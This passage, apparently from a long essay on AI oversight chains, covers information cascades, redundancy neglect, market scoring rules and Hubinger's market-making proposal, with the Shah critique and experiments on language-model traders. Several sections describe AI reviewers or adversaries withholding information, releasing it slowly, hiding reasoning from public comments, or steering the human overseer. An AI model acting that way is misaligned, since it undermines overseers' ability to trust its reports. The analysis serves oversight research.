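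The chance of a wrong cascade also depends heavily on what reviewers do when the evidence is tied. In their original model, Bikhchandani and colleagues assumed that people in a tie flip a coin. Two matching verdicts may then come from one piece of evidence and a coin toss. By their formula, the chance of a wrong cascade at p = 0.7 is 24.7%, and the chain loses more than half of its advantage over a single reviewer.

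### Why a shared number can avoid a cascade

A number can carry more information than a verdict. Suppose the reviewers pass on the probability that the program is secure, starting at 0.50. The first finds favourable evidence and raises the estimate to 0.70. The second and third each find equally strong evidence of a flaw and lower it to 0.50 and then 0.30. Each piece of evidence multiplies or divides the odds by 7/3, so every reviewer changes the number and none of the evidence is lost.

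After 21 turns, the estimate is above 0.5 if and only if at least 11 reviewers found evidence of security. The chain therefore makes the same errors as the majority vote, at a rate of 2.6%, although each reviewer has seen only the latest value. Lee (1993) established a more general result. As Vives (2009) explains in *Learning from others and herding*, people eventually find the truth if they can choose from a continuous range and their reward depends on how close they come to the best choice.

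Showing each reviewer only the latest value works badly when that value is a verdict. Suppose the earlier verdict and the reviewer's own evidence are each right 70% of the time. When they conflict, the reviewer can do no better than pick one, so the new verdict is also right 70% of the time, and the error stays at 30% however long the chain. With the same evidence, the same reviewers would have an error of 15.5% if they saw all earlier verdicts and 2.6% if they passed on a probability instead of a verdict.

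Several ordinary features of a chain can make a number function more like a verdict. In their review, Bikhchandani and colleagues give the example of a scale that stops at 0.75. Everyone more confident than that writes 0.75, and a cascade begins once the accumulated evidence is so strong that one contrary finding wouldn't bring a reviewer below the limit. The review also cites evidence that people tend to choose round numbers.

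Opting out has a similar effect, since reviewers who found nothing and reviewers who found something too minor to justify a change both leave the estimate at 0.80. The review calls it a partial cascade when people with different evidence act the same way. Small pieces of evidence that would matter together then stay hidden.

Letting people answer on a fine scale does not prevent early errors from persisting if only an exactly right answer earns a reward. In the main model in Banerjee's paper, people choose from a continuous range of options but gain nothing from being close. They therefore copy a promising choice instead of moving part of the way towards their own evidence, and they can all settle on a wrong option.

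Giving reviewers more than two options usually helps, even if the scale is not continuous. *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings* (Eyster and Rabin, 2010) derives a limit on how often rational people can settle on a mistake. Suppose the strongest evidence against a false claim would make someone 95% sure it is false. The chance that everyone settles on the claim is then at most about 5% with two options and about 1% with four evenly spaced ones. According to the review, an extra option can also do harm if it is an attractive compromise. Reviewers who can say "probably secure" might all settle on that before they have used much of their evidence.

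### Strong evidence and slow learning

The basic model gives every reviewer evidence of the same strength, so two matching verdicts always outweigh a reviewer's own evidence. Smith and Sørensen (2000) showed that a wrong consensus cannot last forever if evidence can be arbitrarily strong, or "unbounded", even if reviewers can give only yes-or-no verdicts. However many reviewers have agreed on a wrong verdict, one will eventually have strong enough evidence to contradict them. Later reviewers take that contradiction seriously because they know that only strong evidence could have led to it. If the strength of evidence is limited, the record of verdicts never provides as much evidence as two of the strongest possible findings.

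A working attack is close to proof that a program is insecure, but an inspection rarely provides equally strong evidence that it is secure. In a chain of verdicts, a false "secure" is therefore probably easier to correct than a false "insecure", which is fortunate if a false "secure" is the more dangerous mistake.

Vives describes learning from others as self-correcting but slow. As the record comes to favour the right verdict, fewer people have evidence strong enough to make them dissent, so successors learn less from each further agreement. He cites a result by Chamley that beliefs would approach the truth exponentially faster if people could see each other's evidence instead of just their choices.

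Noise can slow a chain of numbers in the same way. Late in the chain, a careful reviewer with one new finding should move a well-founded estimate only a little. If the numbers contain random errors, for instance because reviewers are careless about the second decimal place, later reviewers can't tell whether a small change reflects evidence or error. An infinite sequence of reviewers may overcome this problem, but a developer is more likely to use five or six.

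### Counting the first reviewer's evidence again

The discussion so far has assumed reviewers understand that later estimates partly repeat earlier ones. Eyster and Rabin model people who do not understand this. These people see the whole history of estimates and treat each one as the independent opinion of the person who gave it, which is an extreme form of redundancy neglect.

The second reviewer is right to treat the first estimate as independent. The third reviewer adds their own evidence to the first two estimates, but the second estimate already contains the first reviewer's evidence, so the third counts that evidence twice. The fourth counts it four times (once from the first estimate, once from the second and twice from the third), and the fifth counts it eight times.

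In the following example, the first two reviewers find evidence for a claim and the next three find equally strong evidence against it. Each piece of evidence alone would justify a probability of 0.70 if it supports the claim, or 0.30 if it opposes it.

| Reviewer | Own evidence | Times the first reviewer's evidence is counted | Estimate with correct counting | Estimate with redundancy neglect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
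| 1 | For | 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | For | 1 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | Against | 2 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 4 | Against | 4 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| 5 | Against | 8 | 0.30 | 0.999 |

Most of the evidence is against the claim, but the fifth reviewer is almost certain that it is true. The fourth and fifth reviewers even raise the estimate after finding evidence that should lower it. A finely graded scale does not prevent this, because the problem is how reviewers read the earlier numbers.

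Eyster and Rabin simulated chains of reviewers whose evidence could have any strength. A single reviewer working alone would lean towards the wrong answer 25% of the time. After ten reviewers, the estimated probability of a true claim was 0.05 or less in 11% of the chains with redundancy neglect, compared with 0.2% of the chains with correct counting.

A chain with redundancy neglect is still wrong less often than a single reviewer, but the greater danger is false confidence. A rational person who starts from even odds has at most a 1 in 99 chance of becoming 99% sure of a claim that is false, whereas people who neglect redundancy become nearly certain whether they are right or wrong. If the penalty for an error rises with the fourth power of its size, they do worse on average than someone who ignores all the evidence and always answers 0.5. A developer who accepts any answer with a final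 estimate above 0.95 would be relying on confidence that these chains produce too easily.

The model also implies that a steady favourable estimate is a reason to check the claim again. Repeated counting of the same evidence should quickly push such an estimate towards 1. If it instead stays between 0.90 and 0.99 for many turns, later reviewers must have kept finding evidence against the claim, and the claim is more likely to be false than true.

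### Showing the latest number or the whole history

Redundancy neglect of this kind can only happen when reviewers see the history of earlier estimates. Someone who sees only the latest probability and mistakes it for one person's independent opinion still does the right calculation when they add their own evidence, and in the example this produces the correct estimates. Eyster and Rabin point out that rational reviewers don't need the history either, because the latest number already summarises it. It is therefore safer to show only the latest value if the shared estimate is a probability. But reviewers can't make any progress on a verdict without the history, so a developer who uses verdicts has to accept the risk that reviewers will misread it.

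Hiding the history does not help if reviewers look at the same evidence. Suppose five reviewers read the same test report, which would justify raising an estimate from 0.50 to 0.70. If each treats the report as new evidence, the shared estimate rises to 0.70, then to 0.84, and reaches 0.986 after the fifth reviewer. If they had each judged the report independently, their average would have stayed at 0.70. AI models with similar training may well notice the same clue, so this seems a serious risk for an oversight chain. Recording which evidence each reviewer has already counted would reduce the risk without revealing the earlier estimates.

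Real reviewers may not neglect redundancy as completely as the model assumes. In a model by Bohren (2016), described in the Bikhchandani review, some people decide without seeing what others did, and the rest have to guess how common such people are. Moderate errors in this guess do no lasting harm. If people greatly overestimate how many others decided independently, they can become ever more confident in a falsehood. If they greatly underestimate it, they never settle on an answer, because they treat even a long run of agreement as copying. Laboratory cascade games and experiments with AI models give some idea of how real reviewers behave.

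### How easily new evidence breaks a consensus

A rational cascade is fragile because it rests on very little evidence. Even after a thousand people have said "secure", the verdict still depends on a lead of two early findings. If a developer publishes a test result that points to a flaw and counts as much as one reviewer's evidence, the lead shrinks to one, and the next reviewer's own evidence matters again.

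At p = 0.7, a chain in a wrong cascade reaches the right verdict 59% of the time after receiving one such correct result. A chain in a right cascade ends up wrong only about 5% of the time after receiving an equally strong but misleading result. Publishing new evidence during a cascade therefore helps on balance. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect in their 1992 model for chains of 1,000 people with p = 0.75. Without public information, 81% were in the right cascade at the end. The share rose to 86% with an average of one public finding per chain and to 98% with an average of ten.

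Redundancy neglect makes a consensus much harder to break than a rational cascade does. In the table above, the fifth reviewer's confidence equals eight pieces of favourable evidence, so it would take eight contrary pieces to return it to 0.50. Resistance grows with the length of the agreement under redundancy neglect, but not under a rational cascade. In experiments by Fischer, Mayer and Kimmerle, people changed a judgment less often the longer it had stood, which fits redundancy neglect better. This pattern could also be reasonable if each person who kept the judgment had actually checked it.

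Public information can increase error if it arrives before the first turn. Suppose the developer starts the chain with a model's verdict that is right 71% of the time, while each reviewer's evidence is right 70% of the time. No reviewer's evidence is strong enough to outweigh the verdict, so everybody repeats it and the error rate is 29%, compared with 15.5% without the verdict. This matters for AI oversight because the first assessment may well come from a capable model.

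An expert who goes first can have the same effect. The review mentions that, according to the Talmud, judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted from most junior to most senior, which kept the junior judges from simply following their elders. Cascade theory therefore supports putting the best reviewer last, as do the experiments on the dot-counting task.

### Keeping early reviewers blind to each other

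Banerjee suggests stopping the first few people from seeing anyone else's choice. They then have to use their own evidence, and everyone who follows can learn from all of them. The Bikhchandani review calls such people "sacrificial lambs", because they give up the benefit of learning from others.

A few blind reviewers do not remove the risk in a chain of verdicts. Making the first two reviewers blind leaves the error rate at 15.5% when p = 0.7, because they follow their own evidence anyway. If the later reviewers can see all the verdicts, the error rate falls to 12.5% with four blind reviewers, 6.3% with ten and 2.2% with twenty. Most of this gain comes from pooling independent verdicts, and the chain adds a little when the blind reviewers are evenly split.

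The remedy works better in Banerjee's model than it would with AI reviewers. In the model, two false tips never point to the same option, so if two blind choices match, that option must be right. AI reviewers often share errors, so a match between two of them is much weaker evidence.

Blind reviewers also have a stronger reason to check for themselves, because they have no earlier verdict to copy. In the basic model, a second reviewer who sees the first verdict gains nothing from checking, because contrary evidence would only produce a tie. If checking takes any effort, it is rational for that reviewer and everyone after to copy. The chain's verdict then depends on one inspection and has an error rate of 30%.

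The harm from blinding early participants depends on who bears the consequences of their choices. In Banerjee's restaurant example, the blind diners may get a worse meal so that later diners can get a better one, which is worthwhile only if many people follow. In an oversight chain, nobody acts on the early estimates, so their individual accuracy matters less. But the developer loses the accuracy that early reviewers gain, as in the sequential collaboration experiments, from seeing each other's work and being able to opt out, and blind reviewers who know nothing about the question add noise.

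With only five or six reviewers, making three blind turns at least half the chain into an ordinary poll. A developer who does this should combine the blind estimates once and pass on only the result. If later reviewers see both the separate estimates and the numbers based on them, they can again start to count the same evidence twice.

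## The case that rewards decide the outcome: markets in a shared probability

On the third view, whether a chain corrects early errors depends mainly on what reviewers gain by changing the estimate. Rewarding them for being right is not enough, because they can earn that reward by copying the current estimate. The economist Robin Hanson designed a rule that pays people only for improving the estimate.

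### Paying for improvement

A scoring rule pays forecasters according to the probability they gave to what then happened. The rule is "proper" if forecasters expect to earn the most by reporting what they believe. One proper rule pays the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, apart from constants that set the scale. Scoring rules work well for one forecaster, but when several people give different probabilities, somebody still has to combine those probabilities.

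*Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) avoids this problem with a market scoring rule, which lets anyone change a single shared probability in turn. Each person who changes it receives the score of the new value and pays the previous person's score. Under the logarithmic version, someone who moves the probability from p to r earns ln(r/p) if the event happens and ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't.

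Suppose that an estimate of whether a program is secure starts at 0.5. One reviewer raises it to 0.7 and the next to 0.9.

| Change | Earnings if the program is secure | Earnings if it is insecure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.336 | −0.511 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.251 | −1.099 |
| Both (before rounding) | 0.588 | −1.609 |

If the program is secure, the two payments add up to ln(0.7/0.5) + ln(0.9/0.7) = ln(0.9/0.5), which is what a single reviewer would have earned for the whole change. Hanson (2007) points out in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* that the cost therefore depends only on the first and last values. The developer pays no more for fifty reviewers than for two if they end at the same number. *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010) gives the developer's largest possible loss, which for a yes-or-no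 question that starts at 0.5 is ln 2, or 0.693 in the units of the table.

The second reviewer expects to earn the most by being honest. If they believe the probability is 0.9, moving the estimate to 0.9 gives them an expected reward of 0.9 × 0.251 − 0.1 × 1.099, or 0.116. Stopping at 0.8 would reduce the expected reward to 0.080, and going on to 0.97 would reduce it to 0.063.

Reviewers earn nothing by leaving the estimate alone or copying it, and those who know no more than the estimate reflects should expect to lose money by changing it. The rule thus gives people a financial reason to opt out when they have nothing to add, whereas the sequential collaboration experiments left that decision to participants' own judgment. Hanson expects traders to choose the questions they know most about, and he expects those who overrate their knowledge to lose money.

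Large errors are the most profitable to correct. If the estimate for an insecure program stands at 0.97, a reviewer who lowers it to 0.5 earns ln(0.5/0.03), or 2.81. However, a reward cannot make people reason well. Reviewers who neglect redundancy will lose money on average, but their mistakes stay in the estimate unless a later reviewer profits by correcting them, and a chain of five may have no reviewers left to do so.

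### Waiting and bluffing

Reviewers who have more than one turn may earn more by hiding what they know. *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (2018) finds that proper scoring rules often lead participants in such settings to withhold information or deceive.

In this example, a proof is valid only if both halves are. Each half has an even chance of being valid, so the estimate starts at 0.25. Anna has checked the first half and Ben the second. Anna takes the first turn, Ben the second, and Anna the third. If she is honest at her first turn, she moves the estimate to 0.5 or 0, which earns her 0.216 on average.

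If she leaves it at 0.25 instead, Ben moves it to 0.5 when his half is valid and to 0 when it isn't. When he moves it to 0.5, Anna knows the answer and can move the estimate to 1 or 0, which earns her 0.693. This happens half the time, so waiting earns her 0.347 on average. In some markets she could do even better by first moving the estimate in the wrong direction and later profiting from the correction.

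When two reviewers have separate evidence about the same question, each expects a larger reward from reporting at once than from waiting. If the estimate starts at 0.5 and each has evidence that is right 70% of the time, Anna expects 0.082 from reporting at once and 0.069 from waiting, because Ben's report overlaps with hers and reduces its value. The incentive to hide evidence is therefore greatest when each reviewer holds only part of what is needed to answer the question, which is also when a developer has most reason to use several reviewers.

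Giving each reviewer a single turn in a fixed order removes the problem. Where that is impractical, *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* recommends discounting, which shrinks the payments over time so that a delayed correction earns less. A developer using AI reviewers also has to consider whether turns by copies of one model count as turns by different traders. If each copy acts to increase the copies' total earnings, the model is in Anna's position.

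### Whether paid traders remove errors

Ordinary betting markets have an encouraging record. Hanson cites a market on US presidential elections that was more accurate than major opinion polls in 451 of 596 comparisons. But average accuracy does not show how quickly traders correct a particular error.

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, deliberately introduced errors into 817 markets by making trades that moved the price in a random direction, then recorded prices every hour. The effects faded somewhat but were still visible after 60 days. Markets with more traders, more trading and an outside source of probabilities were harder to move. An oversight chain would usually have few reviewers and no outside source, so rewards alone probably would not protect it from a bad first estimate.

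*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested language models in 4,076 markets under Hanson's logarithmic rule. Three models took turns trading on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a company's profits would exceed a million. Each model had part of the relevant information, and together they had enough to know the answer.

In one version, the answer was yes only if three facts were all true, and each trader knew one of them. All three were true. The first trader should move the price to 0.25, since two facts remain unknown. The second can infer from 0.25 that the first fact is true, and should move the price to 0.5. The third can then move it to 1. In the median market of this kind, the price of the correct answer ended at 0.73. In two easier versions, it ended close to 1.

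In the hardest version, each trader knew two of the three facts, and the answer was yes only if exactly two were true. All three were again true, so the answer was no. The first two traders should both leave the price at 0.5, but the last trader can still work out the answer. If the one fact the last trader doesn't know were false, the second trader would have known the answer and moved the price to 0 or 1. The last trader can therefore infer from the unchanged price that this fact is true. The models seldom managed this, and the correct answer ended at 0.5 in the median market. In more than 19% of these markets, the models became almost certain of the wrong answer.

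Galanis repeated the test with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in April 2026. These models did better in the three easier versions but not in the hardest, where they more often ended near 0.5 instead of being confidently wrong. Newer models may well do better. Still, the hardest version shows a difficulty for any chain in which reviewers can opt out, because an unchanged estimate may be very informative, but only to someone who can interpret it.

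Starting the price at 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 made no detectable difference on average, although it did matter in the hardest version. This is some evidence that AI traders can overcome a bad starting price on problems they understand. The models in the main experiments, from January 2026, also showed signs of secrecy. In 99% of markets, their public comments on average contained less than their private reasoning. They became more open in the third, sixth and ninth rounds, even in markets with a known length of nine rounds, so they don't seem to have followed a careful plan.

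### Settling a market without an outcome

Hanson's rule can't pay anyone until someone knows the outcome. He assumes that people can eventually verify the answer with little controversy, which is reasonable for elections and rainfall. But a developer may never learn whether a program had a hidden flaw, or whether an AI system's advice was the best available.

One partial solution is to investigate a random sample of answers thoroughly and pay reviewers based only on those. Reviewers who can't tell which answers are in the sample still have a reason to be honest about all of them. This doesn't help with questions that even a thorough investigation wouldn't settle.

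*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes paying reviewers according to the last reviewer's estimate instead of the outcome. After each report, the market has a small fixed chance of ending. If the last estimate is 0.9, a reviewer who raised the probability from 0.5 to 0.7 earns 0.9 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.3/0.5), or 0.252. The last few reviewers receive a flat fee instead, because too few people follow them to test their reports fairly.

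Rewarding people for agreeing with a successor gives them a reason to mislead that successor. Srinivasan and colleagues give an example in which the shared estimate starts at 0.5. The first reviewer's evidence justifies 0.49, but they could report 0.99 as if their evidence were much stronger. The second reviewer has hardly any evidence and believes them. Before subtracting the starting value's score, the agreement score is −0.693 for the honest report and −0.055 for the lie. The lie scores higher because two confident estimates that agree score better than two uncertain ones.

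The remedy is to put enough reviewers with new evidence between a reviewer and the final estimate. A lie then has little effect on where the market ends, and a reviewer does best to report the truth. The proof rests on five assumptions:

- Reviewers are rational, don't mind risk, and know this about each other.
- They agree on the probabilities before anyone looks at evidence.
- Different findings lead to different estimates, so later reviewers can work out what earlier ones found.
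- Once the truth is given, one reviewer's evidence says nothing about another's.
- Every reviewer has some minimum amount of evidence, and nobody's evidence is conclusive.

The fourth assumption is the most doubtful for AI reviewers, which often make the same mistakes, as Kohli's panel did. If later models share an earlier model's error, they don't reduce it, and the market rewards the earlier model for predicting their error.

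The number of later reviewers also matters. By the paper's formula, if everyone's evidence is right 70% of the time, a reviewer does best by being honest when at least six independent reviewers follow. If the last six reviewers receive the flat fee, everyone in a chain of five or six receives it. A flat fee gives people no reason to lie, but also no reason to check carefully, and Srinivasan and colleagues leave the effort of checking for later work.

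Reviewers could also all repeat the same uninformative number. This is stable too, because no reviewer could gain by being the only one to deviate, but every reviewer after the first earns nothing. Honest reporting earns more, so reviewers have more reason to settle on it.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is more sceptical and describes an asset in a market of this general kind as a bubble with no fundamental value. It also discusses a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, where the organisers paid traders based on final prices because the replications took too long. The prices predicted 75% of the results correctly, but the traders had expected real outcomes to settle their bets, so this did not test a market where traders expect to be paid on prices alone.

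The criticism seems too strong for the design by Srinivasan and colleagues, which gives a specific reason for the final estimate to follow the evidence. But that reason depends on the design's assumptions, and Srinivasan and colleagues call empirical tests the most important next step. They also suggest a version better suited to oversight, in which the developer places trusted reviewers at the end, so the earlier reviewers have to predict people whom the developer has reason to believe.

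### Predicting what a human will conclude

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, gives a human the final word in *AI safety via market making* (2020). His proposal uses two AI models, a predictor and an adversary. For a yes-or-no question, training works as follows:

1. The predictor gives the probability that a human will answer yes at the end of the procedure.
2. The adversary sees this prediction and writes an argument meant to change it as much as possible, in either direction.
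3. The predictor takes the argument into account and gives a new probability.
4. The models repeat the second and third steps until the prediction stops moving or they reach a limit.
5. The human considers all the arguments and gives a final probability.

The training rewards the predictor for being close to the human's final probability at every step. It rewards the adversary for the size of the change each argument causes. Afterwards, the developer keeps the predictor and discards the adversary.

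Suppose the predictor initially assigns a probability of 0.70 to "this program is secure". The adversary points out that one function never checks the length of its input, and the prediction falls to 0.30. The adversary then points out that only trusted code can call that function, and the prediction rises to 0.65. If no further argument moves it, 0.65 should be close to the probability the human would assign after hearing everything relevant. A well-trained predictor would start near 0.65, because it would already account for both arguments.

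The prediction serves as the shared estimate, although only one model changes it. The human's final belief replaces the outcome that would settle an ordinary market. Hubinger compares the adversary to a trader who can influence the event that traders are betting on. Such a trader profits whenever some action would move the true probability away from the price, so a stable price suggests that no such action remains.

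### Why each model must care only about its own step

The adversary must be "myopic", meaning it tries to do well at the current step and ignores later ones. Otherwise it has a reason to release information slowly. Suppose the prediction is 0.5 and the adversary knows a fact that settles the question. Revealing the fact moves the prediction to 0 or 1 and earns the adversary 0.5.

The adversary could instead begin with a hint that is right 75% of the time. The hint moves the prediction to 0.75 or 0.25, which earns the adversary 0.25. When the adversary then reveals the fact, the prediction moves by another 0.25 if the hint was right and by 0.75 if it was wrong, or 0.375 on average. The total is 0.625, and the adversary would earn more with a longer series of hints. A myopic adversary would reveal the fact immediately, since 0.5 is the most it can earn in one step.

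Before Hubinger's proposal, Katja Grace suggested paying a liar for information that changes one's mind. Paul Christiano rejected the idea because the liar would split the information into tiny pieces. Hanson's rule avoids this weakness because the payments for several small changes add up to the payment for one large change. By contrast, Hubinger's adversary is rewarded for moving the estimate in either direction, so it gains from every reversal.

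The predictor needs to be myopic too. Its predictions can affect what the human believes, so a predictor that planned ahead might steer the human towards an answer that is easy to predict. Hubinger argues that most other proposals for training safe AI also need some form of myopia. He thinks single-step myopia is easier to verify, because an overseer only has to detect whether a model is planning over several steps at all. He proposes using the predictor to help inspect both models during training, but says it is unknown whether this would work.

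In Galanis's markets, accuracy did not depend on whether models were told to maximise the current round's payoff or the total over all rounds. This is weak evidence about myopia, because the models planned poorly under both instructions and because a prompt is very different from training that rewards a model for planning.

### How much a human can learn from short arguments

In the comments on *AI safety via market making*, Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, questioned whether the method could handle hard enough problems. He compared it with debate using two terms from the theory of computation. NP is the class of problems for which a proposed solution can be checked quickly. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, and researchers believe it is much larger than NP.

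Shah associates market making with NP because the human has to reach the right answer from the arguments presented. He associates debate with PSPACE because the judge only has to decide which of two arguments is better. A short debate can then settle a question whose full justification would be enormous.

In his example, the human wants to know the sum of a list of numbers, but each argument can mention only two numbers and their sum. In a debate over 1,024 numbers, one side states a total for each half of the list. The other side picks the half whose total it thinks is wrong, and they divide that half again. After ten divisions they reach a single number that the judge can check. In market making, the human has no reason to trust a claim about half of the list and would need 1,023 separate additions.

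Hubinger replied that the adversary could quote the predictor's answers to smaller questions. The human would accept only two kinds of argument: that the sum of a one-number list is that number, or that the predictor gives x for the first half of a list and y for the second, so the total is x + y.

If the predictor is right about all shorter lists, any wrong total for a longer one gives the adversary a profitable argument. The predictor must therefore get one-number lists right, then two-number lists, and so on. A fully trained predictor would give the correct total of any list immediately, without a long transcript. Hubinger thought the same method could in principle extend to every problem a computer can solve, which would reverse Shah's comparison.

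### Circular support

Shah answered that this requires the human to trust the predictor on questions the human can't check. Early in training, the predictor will often be wrong. The adversary can then quote a wrong answer, the human will accept it, and training will reward both models based on a mistake.

This problem is less severe for sums because each list can be split into shorter ones until the human can check the pieces. Other questions may not break down this way, which could allow circular arguments. The adversary could defend "8 − 5 = 2" by quoting the predictor's answer that 2 + 5 = 8, and "2 + 5 = 8" by quoting its answer that 8 − 5 = 2. Each step is valid algebra, so a human who can check only the step would accept both. Shah asks readers to imagine much longer equations in which the error is less obvious.

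The same danger exists in any chain where reviewers can cite the shared estimate as evidence. It resembles the double counting in redundancy neglect, except that here a belief can support itself without any evidence.

Hubinger accepted that the human needs to break questions into smaller ones, and thought this was possible in theory for any question a computer can answer. Shah doubted that people could do it in practice. Another commenter suggested that people would find arguments from simpler cases more convincing, so correct answers would gradually spread from easy questions to hard ones. Shah agreed that this might work for arithmetic, but saw no clear notion of a simpler case for most questions.

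He also acknowledged that circular support might not matter, because there are usually many ways to argue for a true answer, and a false answer would have to survive all of those arguments. Both men said they would like to see experiments.

### The coin flips

Shah's second example concerns whether training would settle on the truth. Many coins have been tossed, and the human wants to know how many landed heads. The models can see every coin, but the human can look at only one per turn. The human estimates the total by counting the heads seen so far and adding half the number of unseen coins.

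Suppose there are 1,000 coins, of which 600 landed heads, and the adversary shows the human ten of them at random. If six are heads, the human's final answer is 6 + 990/2, or 501. The predictor's task is to match that answer, so it should predict about 501, even though it has access to the true count of 600.

Each coin also moves the human's answer up or down by half a head, so the adversary earns a reward every turn. If the predictor gave the true number from the start and never changed it, the adversary would earn nothing. Shah therefore argued that the adversary has a reason to avoid the pattern of play in which the predictor tells the truth. Even if there were time to show every coin, the adversary might sometimes stay silent to keep the predictor uncertain.

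Hubinger replied that such an adversary would not be myopic in his sense, because it would choose its behaviour partly to affect how the predictor learns. His adversary takes the predictor as given and picks the best argument at each step. Shah then asked how one would train a model that is myopic in this way, and identified this as the part of the proposal that fails. He expected that training would not lead to the truth in the coin example, even with unlimited data.

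The dispute seems to depend on whether developers can train the kind of myopia that Hubinger describes. His reply shows that the bad outcome does not follow from the reward at a single step. But it does not show that ordinary training, in which both models adapt to each other over many rounds, would produce a myopic adversary. The first part of the example is also still a problem for any adversary that reveals only a small random sample, because the human's belief can then be reasonable but far from the truth.

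### A settled belief can still be false

Once the prediction stops moving, the developer can see what the human will believe. But Hubinger acknowledges that some false arguments may convince people more than any true argument, even after they have heard every reply. He thinks market making is probably less vulnerable to this than debate, because the adversary can argue for any answer while a debate covers only two, but he does not hold that view strongly.

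He hopes that later arguments will expose earlier lies. To help expose them, the adversary could question a saved copy of itself from an earlier turn and inspect how that copy arrived at its argument. If lies were always exposed, they would not change the final answer, and a good predictor would ignore them from the beginning. However, one commenter pointed out that the adversary might find a message that persuades the human to stop reading. The prediction would then settle at once, before any later argument could correct it.

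Beliefs can also take far longer to settle than any training procedure allows. Another commenter imagined asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy was a good idea, a question people have argued about for centuries and still disagree on. If training always stopped after a fixed number of rounds, the predictor would learn what someone thinks at that point, which might depend mostly on their background. Hubinger would prefer to train until the human's view stops changing, but he could not say how the predictor would behave on questions that take longer to settle than any in its training.

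The prediction may also never settle. It will keep changing if the adversary can always find something that moves the human away from the current answer, even when that answer is correct. In the terms used for chains, such a human has a high spoil rate, and rewarding the adversary for every change would make that weakness easier to exploit.

### A test with language models

*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tested a simplified version on questions with known answers. One copy of a language model acted as the market maker and gave a claim, its reasoning and a probability. A second copy acted as the trader and wrote a one-sentence argument to move that probability as far as possible. The market maker then judged the question again with the trader's earlier arguments in view. The process stopped after ten judgments, or earlier if the last three probabilities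 lay within 0.2 of each other.

The researchers compared the accuracy of the market maker's first and last judgments. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead models to repeat common misconceptions, accuracy rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points for the GPT family, 6.1 for Qwen and 5.0 for Llama. The other tests covered everyday dilemmas (Scruples), general knowledge (CommonsenseQA 2.0) and two kinds of moral judgment (ETHICS). The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for some of the models.

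| Model | TruthfulQA | Scruples | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ETHICS, common sense | ETHICS, justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +2.5 | +1.6 | −1.2 | +1.7 | −0.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +0.5 | −3.3 | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −0.9 | +1.1 | −0.5 | −3.0 | −2.6 |
| Qwen 8B | +13.7 | +12.0 | +14.7 | +11.3 | +18.2 |
| Qwen 235B | +5.7 | +13.0 | +6.2 | +6.9 | +0.4 |
| Llama 70B | +17.0 | +4.3 | +1.2 | −1.4 | −1.6 |

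The family averages hide large differences. Both gpt-oss models became less accurate on four of the five datasets. Most of the Llama gain on TruthfulQA came from the 70B model, and the other three gained only about 1 point on average. Gho and colleagues suggest that mid-sized models benefit most because they reason well enough to use the arguments and still have many errors to correct. This fits the earlier arithmetic of repair and spoil rates. But the paper gives only net changes, so it's unclear whether the models that lost accuracy repaired few errors or spoiled many correct answers.

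It is also unclear how much the trader contributed. The market maker had up to ten attempts, and the main comparison was with its first attempt. A fairer baseline would have let the same model revise its answer up to ten times without seeing any arguments. Gho and colleagues do report accuracy up to 8% higher than with debate, but they give no breakdown of that comparison.

The experiment provides little evidence about whether rewards make a chain accurate. The researchers gave the models instructions in prompts instead of training them on the payoffs in Hubinger's proposal. They also judged success against known answers, and the market maker did not have to predict a human's final belief. The same model played both roles, so the market maker probably shared the trader's blind spots and could not learn about them from the trader's arguments.

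The experiment also did not include deceptive traders. The sample prompt told the trader not to make up information, and the researchers assumed good faith on both sides. In the full proposal, the adversary is rewarded for any argument that moves the prediction, so a developer would need to know how often the market maker resists persuasive but false arguments.

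## Do people defer too much to the answer they are shown?

A reviewer who gives the shown answer too much weight passes on its errors, and one who gives it too little replaces good answers with worse ones. Arguments that errors get corrected rely on experts overruling values they find implausible, while arguments that errors persist rely on people setting aside their own evidence when earlier verdicts contradict it. Since the 1990s, economists have studied how people weigh their own evidence against earlier answers, using games in which the researchers know the exact strength of each piece of evidence and can calculate how much weight the earlier answers deserve.

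### Cascade games

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, produced the first information cascades under controlled conditions. They drew balls from one of two urns without telling participants which. Each participant privately saw one draw and then publicly guessed the urn, knowing the earlier guesses but not the earlier draws. Correct guesses earned money. A cascade usually formed when the early guesses were one-sided enough to make it rational.

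*Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) combined 13 experiments on games like this one and found that people followed others too rarely. A rational participant would contradict their own draw whenever it was more likely to be wrong than right, but the average participant did so only when the odds against their draw were worse than 2:1. When following others was the better choice, most people did not do it.

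Part of this failure came from the method. In *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, a comment on the study, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) pointed out that Weizsäcker had estimated the quality of the evidence from the draws in the data, although participants knew the true probabilities. A few unusual draws could therefore make following others look profitable when no participant could have known it. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues tested the method on simulated players who understood the game but made occasional mistakes. These players chose correctly 88% of the time when following others was profitable, but Weizsäcker's method estimated 61%.

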